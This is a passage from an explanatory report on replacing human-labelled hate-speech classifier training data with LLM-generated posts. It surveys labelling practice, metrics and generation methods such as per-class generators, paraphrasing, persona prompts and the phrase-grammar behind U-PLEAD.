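# Replacing Human-Labelled Hate-Speech Training Data with Synthetic Posts: How Much Can Be Swapped Out

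## What does it mean to replace human-labelled hate-speech data with synthetic posts?

A hate-speech classifier is a program that gives a piece of text, usually a social-media post, a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Platforms use these labels to decide which posts to remove or pass to a human moderator. To build a classifier, developers take a modest-sized language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and train it further on thousands of posts that people have read and labelled. This has been the usual method since about 2018, according to *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection* (Casula, 2024). The labelled posts are the human-labelled data, which papers in the field also call gold data.

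A synthetic post is one that a large language model writes, or rewrites from a real post, as training data. Researchers have proposed replacing some or all human-labelled posts with synthetic ones.

### How people build a labelled dataset

Hateful posts are rare. Casula cites an estimate that at most 3% of posts on Twitter (now X) are abusive, and calculates that a team would have to label over 33,000 random tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. Teams therefore look for posts that are more likely to be hateful. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found that 73 relied on keyword or hashtag searches, 26 drew on pages likely to attract abuse, and 25 followed particular users. According to a figure Casula quotes, this targeted collection raises the abusive share of a typical dataset to about 36%. But if posts are collected because they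 contain certain words, a classifier can learn to treat those words as signs of hate, whatever the post means.

Annotators then read the posts, usually more than one to a post, and the team combines their votes into a single label. In 48 of the datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, that label is the majority vote. In 27, annotators from outside the original pool help settle disagreements, and nine datasets leave out the posts on which annotators disagreed.

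The way researchers combine annotators' answers into labels changes the data. Measuring Hate Speech, a corpus of YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments, includes each annotator's answer (hateful, unclear or not hateful). In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) scored these answers 2, 1 and 0 and called a post hateful if its average exceeded 1, which left them with 35,242 posts, about 26% of them hateful. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) used the same corpus but kept only the comments that a strict majority had labelled hateful or not hateful, which left about 32,500.

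Annotators also agree less often than the finished labels suggest. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had six crowdworkers label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. Agreement was between 0.43 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An expert who relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels matched the majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The majority label is therefore a fair guide, but some of a classifier's apparent errors reflect disagreement among people.

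Definitions of hate speech differ too. Of the 135 datasets, 23 give no definition, 71 borrow one and 41 state their own. An insult that targets men for being men would count as hateful under the definition behind HateCheck, a set of constructed test cases, because that definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. It would not count under the definition behind Dynamic, a dataset of posts that annotators wrote to fool classifiers, because that definition excludes men as a target. A post that merely swears is "offensive" in the Offensive Language Identification Dataset and harmless in HateCheck. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, give the example "Artists are parasites", a dehumanising comparison that is not hate speech under their policy because being an artist is not a protected characteristic. Girón,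 Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, conclude from earlier work that classifiers frequently learn shortcuts that are specific to one dataset and fail on others.

### Scores and tests

Because hateful posts are the minority, accuracy, the fraction of all posts classified correctly, can mislead. Suppose a test set holds 100 posts, 10 of them hateful, and a classifier flags 12 posts, 6 of which are hateful. Its precision on the hateful class, the fraction of flagged posts that are hateful, is 6/12 = 0.50. Its recall, the fraction of hateful posts that it flags, is 6/10 = 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60) ≈ 0.55. The same calculation for the "not hateful" class, where the classifier labels 84 of 90 posts correctly and wrongly includes 4 hateful ones, gives 0.94.

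Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so the 10 hateful posts together count as much as the 90 others. Micro F1 pools all the predictions before computing the score, and it equals the share of correct predictions when every post gets exactly one label. The table compares this classifier with one that never flags anything.

| | Flags 12 posts, 6 correctly | Flags nothing |
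|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 6 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| F1, hateful class | 0.55 | 0 |
| F1, not-hateful class | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Macro F1 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Micro F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both classifiers have the same micro F1. Micro F1 is also less sensitive than macro F1 to small losses on the rare class: if the first classifier misses one more hateful post, micro F1 falls by 0.01 and macro F1 by nearly 0.04. Paschalides and colleagues chose macro F1 for this reason, since hateful posts make up between 24% and 69% of each of their four test sets. Calabrese and colleagues report micro F1, over five classes rather than two, so a drop of 0.02 does not represent the same loss in both papers.

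Precision and recall are also worth reading separately. In the test by Paschalides and colleagues on HateXplain, a dataset of Twitter and Gab posts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts. But only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful, so about half the flagged posts a moderator reviewed would be false alarms.

Developers must also choose which posts to test on. An in-domain test uses real posts held back from the same dataset as the training data, so the source, definition and annotators stay the same. Keeping the training and test sets separate takes some care. For example, many posts in the Dynamic dataset are small edits of one another, and Paschalides and colleagues had to remove 14.7% of its training texts because they were copies or variants of texts held out for testing or validation. An out-of-domain test uses posts from another source, topic or labelling scheme.

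A classifier can score much lower on a different dataset than on held-out posts from the one it was trained on. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on one dataset at a time, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 on held-out posts from the same dataset. When trained on Measuring Hate Speech, it scored 0.43 on Dynamic and 0.27 on HateCheck, where labelling each post by coin toss would score about 0.50 and 0.48. The only good result across datasets was 0.845, from training on Dynamic and testing on HateCheck, both of which consist of texts people wrote to probe classifiers. Source, definition and annotators all change at once between datasets, so we cannot tell which of them caused the drop.

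### Why people want to replace the data

Saving money is the easiest motive to measure. Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for 5,000 labelled comments, or about 8 cents each. At that rate, labelling Casula's 33,000 random tweets would cost about $2,700 with one annotator per tweet. That is manageable for one English dataset, but the cost recurs with every new language, policy and change of slang, and qualified annotators are scarce in many languages.

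Labelling hate speech also harms the people who do it. Casula lists psychological distress, burnout and desensitisation among the effects on moderators and annotators. Hakimi and colleagues, whose annotators had to read xenophobic comments, explicitly aim to reduce human exposure. Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, make the same case for cyberbullying, where the data concern children.

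To protect the privacy of the people who wrote the posts, many teams publish only post IDs, and anyone who wants the dataset must fetch the texts from the platform. They can't fetch posts that the author or the platform has deleted. Platforms delete abusive posts in particular, so these datasets shrink over time and tend to lose the examples that were hardest to find. A synthetic dataset has no such authors to protect, so its makers could publish it whole. They could also update it more easily as topics and vocabulary change, which matters because classifiers trained on posts from one period do worse on later ones.

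Last, some groups hardly appear in the existing data. Among the datasets that *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024) covers, 38% deal with hate based on race, 35% on gender, 32% on religion and 22% on sexuality, while age, body image and social class are under-represented. Casula found no dataset devoted to abuse of old or disabled people. A language model can, in principle, write posts about any group on request.

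### Why train a small classifier at all?

A large model that can write and label hateful posts could also do the moderating itself, with no training set, but running one on every post is often too slow and expensive for a big platform. For this reason, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), large models typically handle the doubtful cases while smaller ones deal with the bulk. Paschalides and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol took a median of 1.4 seconds per text and cost $1.18 per thousand texts, while Laya, built on a BERT-family encoder and running on a single graphics card, took 0.05 seconds.

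Cost is a weaker reason to train a classifier than it was. Jev, a hosted model that only chooses among fixed answers, cost 3 cents per thousand texts in the same experiment and came within 1.6 points of GPT-6 Sol on HateCheck. A trained classifier still offers a fit to one particular set of labels. On Measuring Hate Speech, DistilBERT trained on that corpus scored at least 0.80 and GPT-6 Sol scored 0.68, although on Dynamic GPT-6 Sol scored higher (0.90 against 0.80). A dataset's written definition captures only part of how annotators apply it, so giving the definition to a model that wasn't trained on the labels does not reliably produce the same fit. When Paschalides and colleagues tried this with seven models on four datasets, agreement with the annotators rose significantly in 8 of the 28 cases and fell significantly in 8.

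### Replacement, augmentation and machine labelling

Three different practices go by the name of using a language model to make training data. Imagine a team with 4,000 human-labelled posts.

| Practice | Training set | Who wrote the posts | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1,000 real + 3,000 synthetic = 4,000 | People and a model | Annotators for the real posts |
| Augmentation | 4,000 real + 3,000 synthetic = 7,000 | People and a model | Annotators for the real posts |
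| Machine labelling | 4,000 real, or many more | People | A model |

(How a synthetic post gets its label depends on how the model came to write it.)

In a replacement experiment, Calabrese and colleagues mixed synthetic posts with posts from PLEAD, a human-labelled dataset, in set proportions, keeping the total equal to the size of the original PLEAD training set. Casula's thesis contains augmentation experiments, which add synthetic posts to a starting set of 500 or 2,000 real ones. Kazemi and colleagues tried both methods on WhatsApp conversations in which school pupils had acted out bullying, using synthetic batches 10% to 200% the size of the real data. Adding a batch twice the size of the real set makes the training set two-thirds synthetic, but it replaces no real posts and saves nothing on annotation. The score may also rise simply because the classifier saw more examples.

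Papers use "data augmentation" in different senses, so a claim that it works can refer to several different experiments. Calabrese and colleagues use the term for a method in which synthetic posts replace real ones. Casula uses it for new text derived from existing posts, as opposed to text that a model writes without them.

Machine labelling is easy to confuse with replacement by synthetic posts, because in both cases a model does work that people did. Hakimi and colleagues used real TikTok comments throughout and changed only the source of the labels. With the same 3,800 comments, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels roughly matched or beat those trained on the crowd's labels for all four base models tested. Classifiers trained on about 24,800 machine-labelled comments beat those trained on the 3,800 human-labelled ones for three of the four. The larger machine-labelled set cost $28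 to label, against $316 for the human-labelled set. The result depended on splitting the labelling into two questions, whether a comment refers to immigrants and whether it portrays them negatively. With 3,800 comments, labels from a single question produced worse classifiers.

This is good evidence that a model can replace annotators on that task, but it is not evidence about synthetic posts. TikTok users still wrote the comments, and a classifier could learn their spelling, sarcasm and choice of targets regardless of who supplied the labels. Machine labelling cuts cost and spares annotators from reading hate speech, except for those who label the test set (1,200 comments in this case). However, it does not solve the privacy problem, and it cannot supply posts about a group if nobody has collected any.

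### The question, stated exactly

Suppose a dataset has N human-labelled training posts. To replace a share s of them, developers train a classifier on (1 − s)N of those posts plus sN synthetic ones, then test it on held-out real posts from the same dataset. The score at s = 0 is the baseline. The replaceable share is the largest s at which the score is no more than a stated margin below the baseline. Calabrese and colleagues, for instance, measured the score at s = 0, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.

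Holding N fixed prevents differences in training-set size from affecting the comparison. To find out whether the synthetic posts contribute anything, developers also need to train a classifier on only the remaining (1 − s)N real posts. The test is in-domain because a platform or research team usually wants a classifier for its own posts under its own definition. An in-domain test also keeps the source, definition and annotators constant, so a change in the score comes from the swap, apart from random variation between training runs.

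## How are synthetic posts written and labelled, and what human data do they still need?

Synthetic posts need labels to be useful for training, but paying people to label every one would defeat much of the purpose. Methods therefore take labels from the real posts the generator learned from, the post it rewrote, another model's judgement, or the labelled phrases that went into the text. The source of the labels largely determines how much human labelling a method uses, which is often more than one would expect from the share of synthetic posts in the training data.

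### One generator per class

Pendzel, Wullach and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI for Hate Speech Detection*, describe an early method built on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They applied it to five human-labelled datasets, one at a time:

1. They set aside a fifth of the posts for testing and split the rest into hateful and non-hateful.
2. They trained one copy of GPT-2 further on the hateful posts and another on the non-hateful ones, so that each copy picked up the topics, vocabulary and style of its class.
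3. They had each copy write posts of up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) from an empty prompt. Whatever the hateful copy wrote counted provisionally as hateful.
4. They trained BERT on the same human-labelled posts, ran it over the hateful copy's output, and kept only the posts that BERT called hateful with a confidence of at least 0.7 out of 1.

In step 4, a classifier filtered the generated posts and discarded about two thirds of the hateful ones. The remaining posts went into MegaSpeech, a corpus of one million posts with 100,000 hateful and 100,000 non-hateful ones for each source dataset. The source datasets hold only 6,000 to 53,000 labelled posts each, and some have as few as 1,000 hateful ones. The method still relies on human labels, since both the generators and the filter are trained on every labelled post outside the test set.

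Later work still trains generators on labelled posts, partly because prompting alone is unreliable. *ToxiLab* (2024) compared open models using only prompts. Mistral and Vicuna gave usable hate-speech samples at least 85% of the time, two sizes of LLaMA and Bloom did so no more than 10% of the time, and Gemma produced only refusals. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless human-labelled texts. When those texts came only from the hate-speech dataset, a small classifier trained on the resulting synthetic data did slightly worse than one trained on data from prompting (F1 of 0.59 against 0.61). When the texts covered a mix of hate, violence and sexual content, F1 rose to 0.67.

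*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) goes back to small generators, one per toxic class. Each generator is first trained on real posts of its class. Training then alternates between moving the generated texts away from a pool of neutral sentences and making them harder for a second network, the discriminator, to tell from real posts of the class. A large language model supplies only the neutral sentences, because large models tend to make toxic text bland. This method also needs labelled toxic posts for every class it covers.

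### What classifier filtering discards

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, repeated the GPT-2 procedure on six datasets with GPT-3 Curie, a larger OpenAI model. Four of the datasets contain English hate speech, one contains toxic German comments, and one (PCL) contains patronising and condescending language. For each dataset, they trained a toxic and a non-toxic generator and collected about 40,000 samples from each. To choose a filter, they trained five classifiers on the real posts and took the one that did best on the test set. They discarded every sample that the filter classified differently from its intended label or with confidence below 0.7.

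Their counts before and after filtering give these survival rates:

| Dataset | Toxic samples generated | Toxic samples kept | Toxic survival rate | Non-toxic survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (tweets) | 42,540 | 1,521 | 3.6% | 96.1% |
| GermEval (German comments) | 40,935 | 5,154 | 12.6% | 86.3% |
| Founta (tweets) | 41,269 | 5,268 | 12.8% | 99.5% |
| PCL (condescending language) | 44,642 | 10,474 | 23.5% | 97.4% |
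| HatEval (tweets) | 41,273 | 22,587 | 54.7% | 93.7% |
| Stormfront (forum sentences) | 40,259 | 22,988 | 57.1% | 95.4% |

Across the six datasets, the filter kept about 27% of the toxic samples and about 95% of the non-toxic ones. It discarded the largest share of toxic samples in Davidson and the smallest in Stormfront, where it still removed more than 40%.

Almost all the lost posts are toxic ones, which are the hardest to collect. After filtering, the synthetic Davidson set has 27 non-toxic posts for every toxic one. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz originally aimed for 40,000 clean toxic samples but gave up that goal as too expensive. At a 3.6% survival rate, it would have taken about 1.1 million attempts for that dataset alone. Generation was cheap, at $269.80 for the whole project.

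Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suspect that so few samples survived because GPT-3's built-in safety measures made the "toxic" generators write harmless text. That probably explains part of the loss, but it doesn't fit the table well. Stormfront is a white-supremacist forum, yet its samples survived most often. Safety measures should have interfered least with condescending language, which is not hateful, but fewer than a quarter of those samples survived.

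The filter may also be at fault. It was trained on the same few thousand real posts as the generators, so it is most confident about text that resembles them. It may reject a correctly labelled hateful post because the wording is unfamiliar, even though such a post could teach a classifier something new. Someone would have to read a sample of the discarded posts to separate the two explanations.

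### Rewriting real posts

A simpler method is to have a model paraphrase each labelled post, then give the paraphrase the original's label. Casula and colleagues did this with the 30,132 training posts in their version of Measuring Hate Speech. Three open models, Llama-2 Chat, Mistral and Mixtral, each wrote one paraphrase per post. The researchers discarded badly formatted outputs and near-copies of the original, and kept 94% to 97% of the paraphrases.

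They also tried classifier filtering, with a classifier trained on the real posts, and again the hateful class suffered. Before filtering, 26% of the paraphrases carried a hateful label; afterwards, between 2% and 4% did. For Llama-2 that means that roughly 400 of about 7,400 hateful paraphrases survived, or one in twenty, against about 95% of the non-hateful ones. (Filtering raised scores on the corpus's own test set and lowered them on other datasets.)

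Two human annotators relabelled 3,000 paraphrases, half of them from hateful originals, using the corpus's own guidelines. Almost half of the paraphrases had changed label, mostly from hateful to not hateful. The models had often softened the post until nothing hateful remained. In other cases a model refused the task or described the post instead of rewriting it, which happened for 14% of Llama-2's outputs, 11% of Mistral's and 5% of Mixtral's. A smaller number changed from not hateful to hateful, for example when a sarcastic remark became a serious one. Ordinary disagreement between annotators explains some of the changes, but there are too many for it to be the main cause.

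Much of what the filter removed was therefore mislabelled. Developers who paraphrase posts can either keep every paraphrase and train on many wrong labels, or filter them and lose nearly all the hateful examples. Relabelling the paraphrases by hand would avoid both problems, but it would mean labelling each post twice.

### Writing from scenarios and personas

A model can also write posts without being shown any labelled ones. Kazemi and colleagues gave GPT-4, Llama 3 and Grok-2 the same four situations that the school pupils had acted out on WhatsApp, such as a dispute over gender stereotypes in sport, and asked for a whole conversation. The model then labelled each message as harmful or harmless. The researchers tried two labelling prompts, one of which included the guidelines that the human annotators had used.

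No person labelled any of the synthetic training messages, but the researchers still relied on human data. They took the situations and guidelines from the original project, refined their prompts by trial and error on its development set, and used 439 human-labelled messages as the test set.

With this method, the class balance depends on the model. About 30% of messages in the real conversations were harmful, compared with 7% of the synthetic messages from GPT-4, 17% from Llama 3 and 65% from Grok-2. Because the models both wrote and labelled the messages, a low figure could mean mild writing or lenient labelling. A separate count of profanity suggests that the writing itself differed, since GPT-4's messages contained almost none and Grok-2's about twice as much as the real ones. According to *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), Kazemi and others have since built SynBullying,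 which uses several models and gives the participants in a conversation distinct roles.

Examples that people wrote or collected can also guide the model. GPT-3 generated the 274,000 toxic and benign statements about minority groups in ToxiGen, using crowdsourced examples as a guide. Kath and colleagues report that human reviewers then had to correct statements that GPT-3 had put in the wrong class.

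Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, took the approach much further. They wanted varied text, and a model that receives the same request again and again tends to repeat itself. So they varied the imagined speaker:

1. They collected about 457,000 short descriptions of people. GPT-4o inferred some 257,000 of them from hateful posts on the 4chan message board, and the others came from a general-purpose collection.
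2. They selected 2,285 personas that were as unlike one another as possible. The selection procedure repeatedly adds the persona farthest from all those already chosen.
3. They paired each persona with 34 identity groups and with a positive or a negative attitude, which made 155,380 prompts, and sent all of them to eight models.
4. They discarded refusals and cleaned up the formatting, which left 791,283 texts.
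5. Six models judged each text, and it counted as hateful if at least four said so.

Here, judges vote on each text's label, regardless of the attitude the prompt requested. If a model is asked for a negative view and writes something mild, the text stays in the corpus as a non-hateful example. This wastes less text than classifier filtering, but only 13.9% of the texts were labelled hateful, with rates of about 4% for the three commercial models and 15% to 19% for the five open ones. After balancing the classes within each identity group, the team had a training set of 67,452 texts, less than a tenth of the corpus.

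To choose the voting rule, Zhang and colleagues ran the six judges on 14,385 human-labelled posts from HateXplain and compared thresholds of three to six votes. Four votes gave the best F1, 0.82, with a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.74. About a quarter of the posts that the judges called hateful had therefore been labelled normal by HateXplain's annotators. The comparison left out HateXplain's middle category, "offensive", so it tested the judges on the clearer cases.

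In a second check, three people labelled 400 of the synthetic texts, and their majority label matched the judges' on 87%. On the 281 texts where all three people agreed, the judges matched them 98% of the time, which is strong evidence that the judges label clear cases accurately. The other 119 texts are harder to assess because the human annotators disagreed with one another. Four of the six judges were also among the eight generators, so a blind spot in one of those models could affect both the texts it wrote and its votes.

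### Building posts from labelled phrases

Calabrese and colleagues made U-PLEAD by recombining phrases that people had marked in real posts, such as targets, threats and derogatory opinions. Language models then turned each combination into a post. The combination determines the label, so the method needs no judge or classifier filter. The team discarded only the combinations whose phrases the models failed to include in the post, 5.34% of 384,800.

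The check confirms that a finished post contains the phrases, but not that it means what their combination implies. Nobody validated the training posts by hand. However, an expert inspected 800 posts from a test benchmark that the team had built in much the same way, and 76% had the correct label.

The method produces about 100 synthetic posts for each of PLEAD's 3,535 human-labelled ones. But the human labelling is much more detailed than usual, with three annotations per post that each mark the relevant phrases.

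### How much labelling a swap saves

The table applies each procedure, as its developers carried it out, to the earlier example of a team that wants 3,000 of its 4,000 training posts to be synthetic. Every procedure also needs a human-labelled test set, which the table leaves out.

| Method | Human-labelled data behind the 3,000 synthetic posts | Human-labelled posts needed in total | Labelling saved |
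|---|---|---|---|
| One generator per class (Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz) | All 4,000, to train the generators and the filter | 4,000 | None |
| One paraphrase per post (Casula and colleagues) | 3,000 originals | 4,000 | None |
| Labelled phrases (Calabrese and colleagues) | All 4,000, with phrases marked | 4,000 | None |
| Scenario, with labels from the model (Kazemi and colleagues) | A development set for refining prompts | 1,000 plus the development set | Up to 75% |
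| Personas and model judges (Zhang and colleagues) | A calibration set for the voting rule | 1,000 plus the calibration set | Up to 75% |

In the first three rows, 75% of the training set is synthetic, but the team has still labelled 4,000 posts. The classifier is not trained on the replaced posts, but they were needed to generate the synthetic ones.

The team could cut its labelling by three quarters by writing three paraphrases of each of the 1,000 posts it keeps, or by training the generators on those 1,000 alone. But the synthetic posts would then be based on a quarter of the original material, and a result obtained with all 4,000 posts would not carry over. In the last two rows, the reduction in labelling depends on the size of the extra labelled set. A set of 14,385 posts, the number Zhang and colleagues used, would cancel the reduction for a team this small, though choosing between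 four voting thresholds should take far fewer.

Synthetic posts can be useful even when they save no labelling. A team that already has a labelled dataset may want to publish a synthetic version instead, to protect privacy. It still needs to check whether the synthetic posts reveal private information. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz warn that a model trained on private text can reproduce some of it, and they call for privacy tests of their own method.

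### Machine labels on real posts

If the aim is to save labelling, a team can also leave the posts alone and have a model label them. In theory this should work better than synthetic text. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split the error of a classifier trained on machine labels into two parts:

error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

P is the true probability of each label for a given text, P_S is the probability that the labelling model assigns, and P̂ is what the classifier learns. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E is the average over possible training sets. The second part shrinks as the training set grows, but the first part, the labelling model's own error, stays the same however many posts the model labels, so scores stop improving early. If the texts are synthetic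 too, they add a further error because they differ from the posts people write. Lu and Smith conclude that a team with plenty of real unlabelled posts should prefer labelling them to generating both texts and labels.

Their experiments show how large the labelling error can be. They trained RoBERTa five times on human labels and five times on labels from each of two small models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One of their four datasets consists of tweets that annotators had sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither, with very unequal class sizes. These are the results on it:

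| Source of training labels | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Test posts given the same label in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.1% | 0.75 | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 86.9% | 0.65 | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 83.9% | 0.57 | 77.5% |

Macro F1 fell much further than accuracy, which indicates that the losses were concentrated in the small classes. The researchers read through the errors and found that both the labelling models and the classifiers trained on their labels did worst on minority classes. The classifiers were also unstable. When trained on labels from the 3-billion-parameter model, they labelled more than half of the test posts differently depending on the training run, which a moderation team would see as arbitrary. Using the larger labelling model did not fix this, and macro F1 was lower still.

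Lu and Smith tried two remedies that both use some human labels. The first replaces the model's least certain labels with human ones. On the tweets, it raised macro F1 only to 0.61 and made the predictions less stable. The second asks the model to label each post several times, with different examples in the prompt, and has people label the posts on which its answers vary. It brought macro F1 back to 0.74, almost the level reached with human labels, but 23% of the test posts still changed label between runs, about twice as many as with human labels.

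These results come from small labelling models. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, performed about as well as crowd workers in the TikTok experiment by Hakimi and colleagues, but that task had only two classes. The tweets had to be sorted into three, and even people find it hard to separate hateful posts from offensive ones. The 2025 finding is therefore best read as a warning about weak labelling models and rare classes, not as evidence that machine labels always fail.

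Adding more labelling models helps only if they make different mistakes, because a majority vote among models with the same bias repeats that bias. Many models do share one. Kath and colleagues describe a study in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, two models trained to follow instructions, labelled too few posts as abusive. Llama-2 Chat and GPT-3.5, which had also been through safety training based on human feedback, labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across datasets and prompts.

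Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, compared ways of combining such models. Four open models labelled 240,647 German, English and Vietnamese texts from web forums and similar pages. Their labels differed widely, with Llama 3.1 marking 0.2% of the texts as hateful and Gemma 2 marking 6%. The researchers combined the four models' probabilities by a simple average and by a vote in which two of four were enough to call a text hateful. They also used LightGBM, a decision-tree method that they trained on seven human-labelled datasets to learn how much weight to give each model.

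They then trained two language models of different sizes on the results and tested both on sixteen human-labelled datasets. These are the macro F1 scores over all the test posts:

| Training labels | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.548 | 0.761 |
| Machine, vote | 0.565 | 0.728 |
| Machine, average | 0.569 | 0.759 |
| Machine, LightGBM | 0.631 | 0.751 |
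| Human plus LightGBM | 0.654 | 0.767 |

The small model did clearly better with LightGBM's labels than with human labels alone, but there were more than twice as many machine-labelled texts as human-labelled ones, which may explain some of the gain. For the larger model, no set of machine labels beat the human ones, and a plain average did slightly better than LightGBM. Adding machine labels to human ones improved the larger model by only 0.6 points. LightGBM also has to be trained on human labels, so the small model's gain still depends on seven labelled datasets.

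Machine labelling of ordinary web text also yields few hateful examples, because hate speech is rare. The four models labelled 240,647 texts, of which LightGBM marked 3,122 as hateful, or about one in 77. Labelling that many texts was practical for Dang and colleagues because it took only about 22 hours on a single graphics card, but the training set was still almost 99% neutral. They attribute the larger model's losses on German to this imbalance, where training on the machine labels made it more likely to call a post neutral.

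## How could three quarters of one hate-speech dataset be replaced?

Building synthetic posts from labelled phrases saves no annotation, but it allowed Calabrese and colleagues to replace 75% of PLEAD's training set with posts from U-PLEAD. Some of their models marked phrases in a post, and a fixed rule turned those phrases into a label. After the swap, these models scored less than 2 points lower on PLEAD's own test posts. Models trained on the same mixture to label the whole post in one step scored 12 points lower.

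### Intents and slots

Moderators apply a written policy, but a classifier usually learns only from posts and their labels. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata argued in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022) that labels alone cannot teach a classifier why "Artists are parasites" is not hateful.

Their solution was to split the policy into rules, which they call intents, and to split each rule into the elements that a post must contain to break it, which they call slots. PLEAD's posts divide among the intents as follows:

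| Intent | Slots that must all be filled | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | Target, protected characteristic, dehumanising comparison | 883 |
| Threatening speech | Target, protected characteristic, threat | 585 |
| Derogation | Target, protected characteristic, derogatory opinion | 994 |
| Support for hate crimes | Hate entity (such as a hateful organisation or event), expression of support | 173 |
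| Not hateful | Any other combination | 900 |

In "Artists are parasites", "Artists" fills the target slot and "are parasites" fills the comparison slot, but nothing fills the protected characteristic slot, so the post breaks no rule. Another slot, negative stance, covers posts that quote a hateful opinion in order to reject it. If a post says it is nonsense to call some group parasites, "nonsense" fills that slot and the post is not hateful, even though every slot for dehumanisation is full.

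Researchers draw each annotation as a small tree, with the intent at the top, the slots below it and the words of the post at the bottom. A slot-filling model produces the slots and their words, and the rule then determines the intent, so the model never picks a label directly.

Three crowdworkers annotated each post, so PLEAD has about three trees per post. They marked only one opinion in each post, choosing a hateful one if there was one. An expert who reviewed half of the annotations accepted more than 90% of them for every slot in the hateful posts.

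PLEAD's posts come from Dynamic, a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020, *Learning from the Worst*), rather than from a platform. Twenty trained annotators worked in four rounds against a RoBERTa classifier, which the researchers retrained after each round. PLEAD draws on the second round onwards, in which half of Dynamic's entries were edits of other entries that changed just enough words to flip the label.

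The human-labelled data in this experiment are therefore human-written, but they are not ordinary social-media posts. A single phrase often decides the label, which suits a method based on marking phrases. Comments full of sarcasm, shared context and bad spelling may be harder to divide into slots. Three quarters of the posts are also hateful, a far higher share than on any platform.

### A grammar for recombining phrases

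In real posts, particular insults tend to go with particular groups. A model trained on such posts may learn to recognise an insult only in its usual company, even when people have marked the insult itself. Calabrese and colleagues wanted training posts in which every phrase turned up in every kind of context, so they wrote a grammar for combining PLEAD's phrases:

- A post is a context followed by expressions, by targets, or by targets and then expressions.
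- Targets are any number of targets and hate entities, including none.
- Expressions are any number of comparisons, threats, negative opinions, expressions of support and negative stances, including none.

A context is the harmless text left when part of a non-hateful post is removed. For example, one PLEAD post is about a friend's little girl who is mixed race. Removing the mention of the girl and her ethnicity leaves "I love it when she comes along with us", which the grammar can combine with other phrases.

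PLEAD has too many phrases to use every combination, so the researchers grouped phrases with similar meanings. They did this with Sentence-BERT, a model that converts phrases into lists of numbers, which are similar when the phrases have similar meanings. For protected groups they relied on the existing annotations, so "woman", "she" and "her" all count as the group "women". They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to add phrases to slots that had few, such as hate entities and negative stances.

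They then chose which trees to generate so as to satisfy five constraints:

| Constraint | Requirement | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Each target, protected or not, is equally frequent in all classes | Treating the name of a particular group as a sign of hate |
| C2 | Each comparison, threat, negative opinion and expression of support has the same relative frequency in all classes | Treating a particular insult as proof of hate |
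| C3 | Each hate entity is equally frequent in all classes | Flagging a post because it names a particular organisation |
| C4 | Each negative-stance phrase is equally frequent in all classes | Clearing a post because it contains "these claims are not true" |
| C5 | Each target and hate entity occurs equally often with each comparison, threat, negative opinion and expression of support | Expecting certain insults to go with certain groups |

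Some trees contain only a protected target and a dehumanising comparison. The 40 clusters of protected targets and 20 clusters of comparisons make 800 pairs, and Calabrese and colleagues generated 16 trees for each pair, or 12,800 in all. Other trees are not hateful because they attach the same comparisons to unprotected targets, such as artists, or add a negative stance.

C1 and C5 are in tension. C5 requires each protected group to appear with expressions of support as often as with comparisons. But under the policy, an expression of support makes a post hateful only if it concerns a hate entity, so the posts that pair support with a protected group would all be non-hateful. To keep each group equally frequent across the classes, the researchers would then have had to make every post with a comparison hateful, and U-PLEAD would have contained no posts that quote hate to reject it.

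They solved this by dividing a tree into a main part, which determines the intent, and injected phrases, which do not affect it. For example, a post can derogate a protected group in its main part and also contain a threat against wasps. Injection let them pair any group with any expression without changing the label.

The balance is still incomplete, because three of the four hateful intents require a protected target. Among the tree structures the paper lists, 60% of those with a protected target in the main part are hateful, compared with 5% of the others. The constraints prevent a model from learning that one group attracts more hate than another, but the presence of a protected group is still a useful clue, as it should be under the policy.

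### From trees to posts

Two language models turned the grammar's 384,800 trees into posts:

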